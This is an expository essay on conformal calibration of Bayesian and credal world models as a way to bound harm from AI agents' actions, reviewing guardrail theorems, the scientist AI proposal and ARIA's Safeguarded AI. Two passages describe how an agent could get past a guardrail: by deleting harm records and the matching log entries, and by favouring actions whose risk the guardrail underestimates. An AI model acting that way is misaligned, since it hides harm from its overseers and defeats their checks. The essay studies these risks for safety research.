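# Conformal calibration of Bayesian and credal world models as a source of harm bounds

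## World models, credal sets and conformal calibration: the basic ideas

Conformal calibration uses the errors in a model's past predictions to set a margin around its next prediction, so that the margin contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the idea in 1998, and it works with any model, even an inaccurate one. Bayesian models, which use data to assign probabilities to rival hypotheses, provide more information, but their results can be badly wrong when none of the hypotheses is true. This matters in AI safety because some researchers want to use a Bayesian model of the world to decide whether an AI system's proposed action is too dangerous to allow, and conformal calibration is relevant because an error in that model could invalidate the limit it sets on danger.

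### World models and harm

A world model predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a proposed action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The term is often used more loosely. Computer-vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its generated video frames look, while researchers who train agents ask whether it improves performance on a task. The second use is the relevant one for questions of harm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as which observations tend to occur together.

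An AI agent that looks after a company's servers, for example, would have a world model that takes the servers' current state and a proposed command, such as deleting a folder of old files, and returns probabilities for their state afterwards. A model that had only learned that full disks tend to occur with slow service could not do this.

Harm is an event, H, that either happens or does not. In the server example, H could be the permanent loss of customer records. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets H = 1 when the harm occurs and gives one way to calculate its probability from a world model. The harm probability is the sum, over all states that might follow the action, of the probability of reaching each state times the probability of harm in it. If deleting the folder has a 4% chance of breaking the backup system, and a broken backup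 system has a 25% chance of leading to lost records, the harm probability is 1%, assuming that nothing else can lose the records.

A harm bound is an upper limit on that probability, or on how severe the harm would be. A guardrail is a check that blocks an action when the predicted harm exceeds a threshold. Such a check is a goal of both the British research programme Safeguarded AI and the proposal for a scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would approximate Bayesian probabilities for claims about the world.

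### Posteriors, credal sets and misspecification

Nobody knows the correct world model, so a Bayesian considers several hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about deletions on the servers, with equal priors. The first puts the chance of harm at 1% per deletion and the second at 20%. If the agent then carries out ten deletions without harm, that run has probability 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, under the first hypothesis and 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, under the second. The posterior is 89% for the first and 11% for the second.

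The posterior predictive is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the eleventh deletion, it is 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 20%, or about 3%.

If the 20% hypothesis is correct, the 3% average understates the danger almost sevenfold. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong whenever the correct member is in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, provided some member holds the correct theory.

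A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single out one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains it with the same picture of a committee. It also gives the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, so the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, which is 2/3 for blue. With both hypotheses about deletions in the set, harm has an upper probability of 20%.

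Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, start from relative likelihood to decide which distributions belong in the credal set. A model stays in the set if its likelihood on the training data is at least a fixed fraction of the best-fitting model's. After ten harmless deletions, the 20% hypothesis has about 12% of its rival's likelihood, so a cut-off of 10% keeps it in and the upper probability stays at 20%. After twenty, the ratio is 1.4%, the hypothesis drops out, and the upper probability falls to 1%. In practice, Löhr and colleagues apply the test to training cases that resemble the new one, so the set is larger where similar cases are few. They want this caution because a treatment policy that does well on average can still give an individual patient the worst possible outcome, and because estimates are least reliable for small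 probabilities.

Both averages and upper probabilities depend on the list of hypotheses. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified if none does. Suppose deletions actually cause harm 6% of the time, so neither the 1% nor the 20% hypothesis is right. After 1,000 deletions with 60 harms, the posterior probability of the 20% hypothesis is about one in a billion, because 1% fits the record less badly than 20% does. The posterior predictive is therefore 1% rather than 6%, and the credal set, with the same 10% cut-off, contains only the 1% hypothesis.

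The toy case follows a general pattern. Jewson explains that, under standard technical conditions, a misspecified posterior settles on the parameter value closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. More data generally does not help. The model's 95% intervals also need not contain their target value 95% of the time. Real models can fit data far more flexibly than a list of two hypotheses, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex ones may be misspecified. Rare dangers add another difficulty, because safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set, as the Shanghai team notes.

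One common statistical repair within the model gives the data less weight in Bayes' rule, so that the posterior narrows more slowly. In the deletion example, the estimate would still reach 1%, only later.

### Conformal calibration in words

In its deletion forecasts, the model put the chance of harm at 1%, but harm occurred in 6% of cases. Conformal calibration turns this comparison of forecasts with outcomes into a rule for adjusting the model's output. It is called a wrapper because it doesn't change the model itself.

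*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) sets out the procedure in a few steps. Suppose the world model forecasts how many minutes of outage each maintenance action will cause, and the company has calibration data from 99 past actions not used to train the model. For each action, the company computes a conformity score, which measures how well the outcome fits the prediction. Here the score can be the actual outage minus the forecast. The company then ranks the 99 scores from lowest to highest and, for a 90% guarantee, uses the 90th as the threshold. If the threshold is 12 minutes and the model forecasts 5 minutes for the next action, the calibrated prediction is an outage of at most 17 minutes, which is a harm bound on severity.

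The 90th place comes from counting. If the new action is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. This holds however bad the forecasts are, but bad forecasts make the bound looser. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poorly fitting model produces large, potentially infinite, prediction sets. If the outage forecasts had been little better than guesses, the 90th score might have been five hours, and the bound would have been valid but too loose to be useful.

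Almost any score will do. For a Bayesian model, Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, regard the posterior predictive as the natural choice, so that an outcome scores well if the model gave it a high probability. (Many authors turn the scale round and let a high score mean a bad fit, as in the outage example. The logic is the same.)

The precise term for "of a piece with the old ones" is exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution, with the new case included, does not depend on their order. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) say more simply that every ordering of the values is equally likely, whatever the values turn out to be. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although each card changes the odds for the next. The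 outages are not exchangeable if the company collected its 99 records in the spring and moved to more fragile hardware in the summer, because the worst scores would then tend to come last.

Given exchangeability, the calibrated prediction has marginal coverage. In symbols,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X describes the new case, Y is its outcome, C(X) is the calibrated prediction and α is the error rate that the user picked, 10% in the example. "Marginal" means that the probability is an average, taken over the calibration data that might have turned up and over new cases of every kind. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the guarantee holds separately for each situation or each action.

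### This case or the long run

A coverage rate that holds on average may be a poor guide to a single case. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a classifier that has only two possible labels and a conformal procedure that returns a set of labels with 95% coverage. Even when the procedure is working correctly, the set sometimes contains both labels, which makes it certain to be right, and is sometimes empty, which makes it certain to be wrong. The 95% is the probability, before the data come in, that the procedure will return a set containing the true label, so it no longer justifies odds of 19 to 1 once the set is seen to be empty.

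A posterior predictive probability takes the data as given and applies to the case at hand, but it is only as reliable as the model. A conformal guarantee concerns how often a procedure succeeds in the long run, and it holds whether or not the model is right, so long as the cases are exchangeable. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, conclude that the two answer different questions and that confusion starts when people treat them as answers to the same one. They find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert uses a carefully chosen prior, but it usually requires the strict assumption of a well-specified model. They prefer conformal intervals for calibration on average under weaker assumptions.

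Because of this difference, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, recommend keeping a probabilistic model as the part that learns and adding the conformal wrapper as the last step, as a guardrail. One can update a Bayesian forecast on new evidence or use it in a plan with several stages. A conformal set comes with a guarantee for one stream of data and does not support those uses by itself. Even a change in the mix of cases can invalidate the guarantee. The 12-minute margin in the outage example was based on the errors of every kind of action in the records, and a different mix would have given a different margin.

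That arrangement looks well suited to a harm check, except that the wrapper's guarantee is about the long run, while whoever must approve or block a single action wants to know about that action.

### A running example

Suppose the server agent proposes two kinds of action. Routine actions make up 99% of its proposals and cause harm with probability 0.1%. Unusual actions make up the other 1% and cause harm with probability 50%. The average harm rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.599%. If the agent carried out 100,000 proposals, the expected counts would be as follows.

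| Kind of action | Proposals | Probability of harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.599% | 599 |

The figures describe what really happens on the servers, whatever a world model predicts.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether calibration can turn a fallible world model into a usable harm bound. They include philosophical arguments about why a Bayesian should care about long-run frequencies, and theorems, only some of which assume a correct model. In controlled experiments, researchers give a model a known flaw and count how often its predictions still cover the truth. They can also use clinical trials and logs of past decisions to check predictions about actions that nobody took in a given case. In the most direct tests, an agent acts on the calibrated predictions and researchers record what happens.

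## Theorems on harm bounds that need a correct model

When one of a Bayesian model's hypotheses is true, theorems can turn the posterior into a harm bound for any action an agent might propose. When none of the hypotheses is true, a conformal wrapper would have to correct these bounds. Yoshua Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the reason to seek such bounds is that safety tests can reveal dangers, but passing them does not guarantee safety.

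### A bound that holds eventually

Bengio and colleagues start with a finite or countably infinite set of hypotheses, which they call theories. They assume that one of them, τ*, is exactly the process that produces the data, and that τ* has a prior probability above zero. Their first theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from τ* and that no two hypotheses are the same distribution.

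Under these conditions the posterior converges to certainty in τ*. After some number of observations, N, τ* therefore has a higher posterior probability than any rival. To get a harm bound for a proposed action x, one calculates for every hypothesis τ the product

P(τ | data) × P(harm | x, τ)

and picks the hypothesis with the largest product, τ̃, which is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. From N observations onwards,

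P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃).

The proof starts from the fact that τ̃ has the largest product, so P(τ̃ | data) × P(harm | x, τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | data) × P(harm | x, τ*). Since τ* now has the highest posterior, replacing P(τ̃ | data) with P(τ* | data) cannot decrease the left-hand side. Dividing both sides by P(τ* | data) then gives the bound, P(harm | x, τ̃) ≥ P(harm | x, τ*).

In the deletion example, with one hypothesis at 1% and the other at 20%, the products after ten harmless deletions are about 0.9% and 2.1%, so the bound is 20%. The fifteenth harmless deletion in a row reverses the order, and the bound drops to 1%. If the 20% hypothesis is true, fifteen harmless deletions in a row have a probability of 3.5%, and the bound would then be too low until the next harm corrected it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that such errors stop after N observations. The theorem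 gives no value for N, although Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions about the hypotheses would yield a rate of convergence.

### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. In the second theorem, each hypothesis is a distribution over whole sequences of observations, and the observations in a sequence may depend on one another in any way. The posterior may then never converge to the true hypothesis, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior probability.

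A rival hypothesis gains on the true one whenever it assigned the latest observation a higher probability. When the true hypothesis generates the observations, the expected ratio of the rival's probability to the true hypothesis's is at most 1, so on average rivals do not gain and the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior does not increase. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If the chance of the price rising by that factor were greater than δ, an investor could expect a profit by buying and waiting for the rise.

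The next step is to build a set of plausible hypotheses. One ranks them from the highest posterior to the lowest, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and everything above it. (This α is a cut-off, unrelated to the error rate α of a conformal wrapper.) The total never exceeds 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α gets in. If

α < δ × P(τ*),

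the true hypothesis is therefore in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the true harm probability can be no higher than the maximum over the set:

P(harm | x, τ*, data) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ, data), over all plausible τ.

The inequality holds for all steps and all actions at once, so it covers any action the agent proposes, even an unusual one. Marginal coverage does not guarantee this.

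The set works like a credal set, and the maximum over it is an upper probability. The relative-likelihood rule of Löhr and colleagues also drops hypotheses that fit the data much worse than the best one. The theorem adds a way to choose the cut-off α, based on δ, the risk the user will accept of excluding the true hypothesis. The cut-off also depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which is hard to determine because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. With equal priors, it is one divided by the number of hypotheses. For the two hypotheses about deletions and δ = 5%, α must therefore be below 2.5%, and the 20% hypothesis stays in the set until the eighteenth harmless deletion in a row.

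Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require the set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ × P(τ*). After ten harmless deletions, this bound is 85%, compared with 20% for the bound that uses the set. The weaker bound can exceed 100% in other cases. The tighter bound is less practical, since the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

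### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both theorems in a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers, or arms, with unknown payoffs. There are ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden vector determines which features are worth a point, and an arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early if a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode. The most rewarding arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

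The agent begins with equal priors on all 1,024 possible hidden vectors and updates them after each reward. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten arms. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model | Probability under the true hidden vector, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at C = 0.1 |
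| Posterior predictive | Average over all hypotheses | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true model |
| First theorem | Probability under the hypothesis with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Second theorem | Maximum over the plausible set | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths and, up to a point, more reward |

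Deaths are common under the true model at C = 0.1 because a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying during the episode. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore a poor limit on the risk of the whole episode.

At intermediate values of α, the second theorem's guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes better and sometimes worse. That is a modest result for the more cautious method, but the game favours averaging, because the simulation draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The prior is therefore exactly right, and the agent always considers the true hypothesis. This means the experiment can measure how much performance is lost through caution when the model is correct, but not whether caution protects against a wrong model.

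A separate run of 10,000 episodes, with arms chosen at random and no blocking or deaths, measured how often the second theorem's estimate was at least as high as the true probability. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is uninformative once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was far above that minimum. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, where a guardrail matters most, large values of α usually produced an underestimate. The good overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms.

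### Harm that nobody records

Even if the true hypothesis is on the list, the records of harm may mislead the model. Suppose one hypothesis predicts whether the server agent loses customer records, and another predicts whether the incident log reports a loss. As long as the log is accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

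Suppose the agent deletes some customer records and the log entries about them. The log shows no loss, which only the second hypothesis predicted, so Bayes' rule moves weight to that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues warn that the shift could be dramatic. The model would increasingly estimate the chance of a report of harm instead of the chance of harm, and an agent could pass the guardrail by keeping harm out of its reports.

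They offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the log first fails. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. The argument does not apply after a first failure. A conformal wrapper would have the same problem, because its calibration data would come from the same log.

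The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which are infeasible to compute for large models. Bengio and colleagues expect to use amortized inference, in which a trained network directly outputs an approximate posterior. They leave open how to correct conservatively for the network's errors. The correction would have to handle more than random errors, because the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

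### Without the true hypothesis

Both proofs require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior. The first theorem relies on Joseph Doob's 1949 result that the posterior converges to the truth for almost every truth drawn from the prior. When the set of hypotheses is countable, "almost every" includes each hypothesis with a positive prior, but a truth with zero prior can be an exception. The final step of the proof also divides by the posterior of the truth, which is zero if the prior is zero. In the second theorem, the lower bound on the posterior of the truth is δ × P(τ*). If the prior is zero, this bound is also zero, so no positive α lies below it.

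Part of the first result holds even without a correct model. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to the truth, as Jewson described. This doesn't give a harm bound, because those hypotheses are the ones that best predict the data as a whole, and rare harms may be a small part of the data.

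The posterior may also never settle on one hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a model with only two hypotheses, which are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose they put the chance of heads at 70% and 30%. When heads are ten ahead, the posterior odds are almost 5,000 to 1 for the first hypothesis, and when tails are ten ahead, they are almost 5,000 to 1 for the second. If the tosses continue forever, each side will get ten ahead again and again, so the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. If heads stood for harm, a guardrail would at times be almost sure that the risk was 30% when it was 50%.

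### The running example with one harm rate

In the running example, routine actions cause harm 0.1% of the time and unusual actions 50% of the time. Suppose each hypothesis in the world model gives all actions the same harm rate. The hypotheses cover the thousand rates from 0.1% to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, with equal priors. The true process has two rates, so none of the hypotheses matches it.

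After 100,000 actions with the expected 599 harms, more than 99.9% of the posterior is on the rate of 0.6%, the one closest to the average. That rate understates the danger of an unusual action about 83-fold and overstates the danger of a routine action sixfold.

The plausible set hardly helps. With δ = 5% and a thousand equally likely hypotheses, α has to be just under 0.005%. The 0.7% rate has a posterior of about 0.045% and stays in the set, while the 0.8% rate has a posterior below one in a trillion and drops out. The harm bound, which is meant to be cautious, is therefore 0.7%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would approve every action, including the thousand unusual ones that account for 500 expected harms. Ten times as much data would also remove the 0.7% rate and lower the bound to 0.6%.

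The error does not show in the totals, because the model predicts about 600 harms in 100,000 actions and about 600 occur. A model with a separate rate for each kind of action would include the true rates among its hypotheses. The same records contain about 500 harms among 1,000 unusual actions, which would bring that model's estimate for such actions close to 50%.

### What the 2026 scientist AI paper guarantees

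The natural response is to make the list of hypotheses so long that it must include the truth. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a formal safety argument for the scientist AI. Their hypotheses are causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. The argument requires at least one of these models to be correct. In support of this, they argue that every known scientific model could be expressed in this way.

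A list of that kind makes the prior on the truth positive but extremely small. The paper's prior favours short descriptions, so suppose each additional bit halves a hypothesis's prior. A correct model that needed 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The earlier theorem on plausible sets would apply only if α were even smaller. If the two simple hypotheses about deletions were on such a list, with similar priors, the 20% hypothesis would remain plausible through a run of more than 3,200 harmless deletions, compared with 17 before. The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. It suggests that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

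The 2026 theorem addresses a different risk, that training might produce a network that steers events towards harm. The scientist AI's training data would record most sources as claims somebody made, not as facts, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the network estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds if it gave no answer.

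The paper calls a network dangerous if it would raise the odds of harm beyond a set limit over its whole period of use. By the theorem, the probability of training such a network is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of randomly initialized networks with similar training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The proof assumes that such a factor exists, and the rest is a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

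They expect a small share because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each user. If each misjudgment had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of the full pattern would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful, because a guardrail with one false belief about what is harmful to people could make all 10,000 misjudgments.

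The paper's guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may differ from the process that produces events. If the posterior were the one-rate model of the running example, a network that reproduced it perfectly would report 0.6% for an unusual action and still be honest by the paper's definition. The missing 49 percentage points would not count as an error under the theorem, which also measures danger with the posterior's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues place honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power outside the paper's scope. They call whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

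They also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase in risk within the limit. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because many acceptable risks can add up, as they did in the bandit. The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about training. With enough computing power, the network approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as it would be with the exact posterior. This result needs the same assumption about the guardrail and also measures safety with the posterior.

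### Safeguarded AI

The British research agency ARIA began from a similar goal but allowed for a second kind of uncertainty. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof that its risk was low enough. The proof would refer to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple wanted that model to combine, in a single framework, Bayesian uncertainty, which can be expressed in probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which cannot. One construction the thesis suggests uses convex sets of probability distributions, or credal sets.

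Dalrymple gives an example of a safety requirement that limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to one in 10,000. Even the routine actions in the running example, with a 0.1% probability of harm, would be at ten times that limit if doing nothing were harmless. Checking such a low rate against outcomes also takes a great deal of data.

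A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model behind it. The thesis treats the model as the ground truth for certification, so it calls for teams of humans to audit the model. With a credal set, the proof must cover more cases, but it would still miss a hazard that no distribution in the set includes, just as a Bayesian average does. In a later revision, Dalrymple also relaxed the standard of proof. Besides strict upper bounds, the programme would consider estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporated adversarial training.

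The programme then dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive anyway. A second thesis followed in May 2026 under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million went from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

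The new thesis still aims to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It also still gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example, but no longer puts a number on that limit. Ammann also includes run-time monitoring among the programme's interests. The monitor would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and flag discrepancies that might matter for safety.

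## The philosophical argument for calibrating a Bayesian model

Run-time monitoring can reveal that a model is wrong, but Bayes' rule by itself gives no reason to monitor, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already under consideration. Several statisticians who favour Bayesian methods have argued that a Bayesian should still compare forecasts with long-run frequencies. This position, called calibrated Bayes, explains why someone who relies on a Bayesian world model might also want a conformal wrapper.

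### Bayes within the model, frequencies outside it

*Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) compares the two main schools of statistics. Bayesians assign probabilities to unknown quantities, given the data. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated use. Little considers Bayesian methods strong for drawing conclusions within an assumed model but weak for building and assessing models, and considers frequentist methods strong for building and assessing models but weak for drawing conclusions within one.

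In one of Little's examples, seven measurements with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 give a 95% interval of 1 ± 0.92 for the true mean. The experimenter then remembers extra sources of error, which put the true standard deviation above 1.5. A Bayesian analysis widens the interval to 1 ± 1.45. The original interval still has exactly 95% coverage, but it doesn't use the new information, and Little knows of no interval with exact coverage that properly accounts for it.

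Little also warns that models are always wrong to some degree and that strict Bayesian inference has no built-in protection against bad ones. George Box's answer in 1980, which Little quotes, was to divide the work. For data Y, parameters θ and a model M,

p(Y, θ | M) = p(Y | M) × p(θ | Y, M).

Box used the last factor, the posterior, for inference. He used p(Y | M), the probability of the data under the model, to criticize the model itself. Donald Rubin proposed a different check in 1984, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the posterior predictive distribution. In the example of the seven measurements, about 6.5% of simulated datasets have a variance as low as the observed one, a probability Little calls low but not exceptional.

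The same check would catch the model of deletions that allows only harm rates of 1% and 20%. After 60 harms in 1,000 deletions, almost all of its posterior probability is on 1%. The posterior predictive probability of 60 or more harms in another 1,000 deletions is then about one in a billion, even though the first 1,000 produced 60.

Rubin wanted statisticians to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice", because a comparison with actual frequencies can prove a Bayesian statement wrong. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (Rubin, 2019) adds that the evaluation should cover more general situations than the model assumed.

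Checks can still miss a serious error. Little cites a 1983 study of survey sampling in which a model that ignored differences between groups could be badly biased even when its assumptions looked plausible in diagnostic tests. Likewise, the one-rate model in the running example would pass a check that did not count unusual actions separately.

### Dawid's theorem

A forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets they consider fair would guarantee them a loss. They are well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a probability of 30% happen in the long run. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster must be certain that they are well calibrated.

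Suppose that each day the forecaster uses everything known so far to give a probability qᵢ for an event, such as rain on the next day. Let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Somebody then selects days for a test. The selection may depend on the past and on the forecast, but not on the outcome still to come. After k days, let pₖ be the proportion of selected days on which the event happened, and fₖ the average forecast for those days. If the number of selected days grows without limit, then

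pₖ − fₖ → 0

with probability one, according to the forecaster's own probabilities.

The proof uses the errors, yᵢ − qᵢ. Before each outcome, the forecaster expects an error of zero on average, because qᵢ is the forecaster's probability for the event. Suppose the error on the nth selected day is divided by n and added to a running total. To the forecaster, this total is like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, with no expected rise or fall. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the nth selected day adds at most 1/(4n²) to the variance of the total, which never exceeds about 0.41. Winnings in a fair game converge to a finite value with probability one if their variance is bounded in this way. By Kronecker's lemma, a standard result, the plain average of the errors, pₖ − fₖ, must then shrink to zero.

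The proof does not depend on the actual weather. If the forecaster's model includes the true process, the forecasts will in fact be calibrated, under mild conditions. Otherwise, the forecaster is just as certain of being calibrated but may be wrong. Dawid imagines a forecaster who names a median temperature for each day and then finds that 80% of the temperatures exceed their medians. However long this record gets, a coherent forecaster must still give tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding the median named for it.

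In the running example, the selection could be all unusual actions. The one-rate model then assigns probability 1 to their long-run harm rate matching its forecasts, which settle near 0.6%. At that rate, the 500 harms that occur in 1,000 unusual actions would have a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Recalibrating would make the forecaster incoherent. If events forecast at 30% happen 20% of the time, the forecaster already used that record to arrive at 30%, so changing the forecast to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information. The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the principle that nothing that could really happen should have a probability of zero, because a coherent forecaster must give miscalibration a probability of zero even though it is common in practice. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere.

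Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, found the theorem less troubling. No finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and a forecaster who had decided in advance how to respond to every possible record would have no reason to change course. Kadane added that no human could plan for every record. He also stressed how little coherence requires, since someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, likewise notes that a coherent Bayesian can start from extremely strong prior information, so coherence can't guarantee a good answer to a real question. Kadane's point about limits is little help with a harm bound, because people have to decide whether to rely on the bound after a finite record.

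Dawid saw no such dilemma for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users apply it tentatively and change or discard it when its predictions fail. A guardrail's world model is a system of this kind, so its operators can recalibrate it without being incoherent themselves. Dawid cautioned that such a change is not guaranteed to improve performance. A conformal wrapper does guarantee coverage, but only on average and only for exchangeable cases.

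### Oakes's proof and Dawid's reply

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could learn from its own record well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this is impossible. For any forecaster, the true chance of rain could depend on the forecast but never equal it. For example, if the true chance is 50 percentage points higher than any forecast up to 50%, and 50 points lower than any forecast above that, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

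Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simpler version, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Belot credits the impossibility result both to Oakes and to Dawid's published comment on Oakes's proof. The dispute was about how much the result matters. Mark Schervish showed that uncountably many sequences of weather defeat every forecasting method a computer could run, and concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a combined probability of zero. That reply relies on the judgement of the forecasters whose confidence is in question. Belot instead measures size by topology and finds that the sequences that defeat a given forecaster are typical.

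Neither way of measuring size shows how often real forecasts fail. Oakes's construction needs a world that reacts to the forecast. The weather does not, but an AI agent might if it learned which actions' harm a guardrail underestimates and proposed more of those actions. A conformal wrapper would not solve this problem, because the agent's proposals would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration data.

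### The first conformal corrections

Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001), in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, tested the conformal alternative under an early name, typicalness. They generated outcomes as a weighted sum of five inputs plus noise, with weights typically around 1 in size. Each of the ten datasets had 100 training cases and 100 test cases. When the Bayesian prior matched the way they had generated the weights, the Bayesian prediction regions contained about the stated percentage of outcomes. They then concentrated the prior on much smaller weights. In the most extreme case, with weights around 0.01, only about 15% of outcomes fell inside the 90% regions. These regions were almost as wide as before, so a user could not have detected the failure from their width. The conformal regions contained almost exactly the stated percentage under every prior.

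On real data, the correction can either widen or narrow the Bayesian regions. For the fuel consumption of cars, the Bayesian regions were too narrow, and the conformal regions were wider. For Boston house prices, the Bayesian regions were wider than necessary, and the conformal ones were narrower and still valid.

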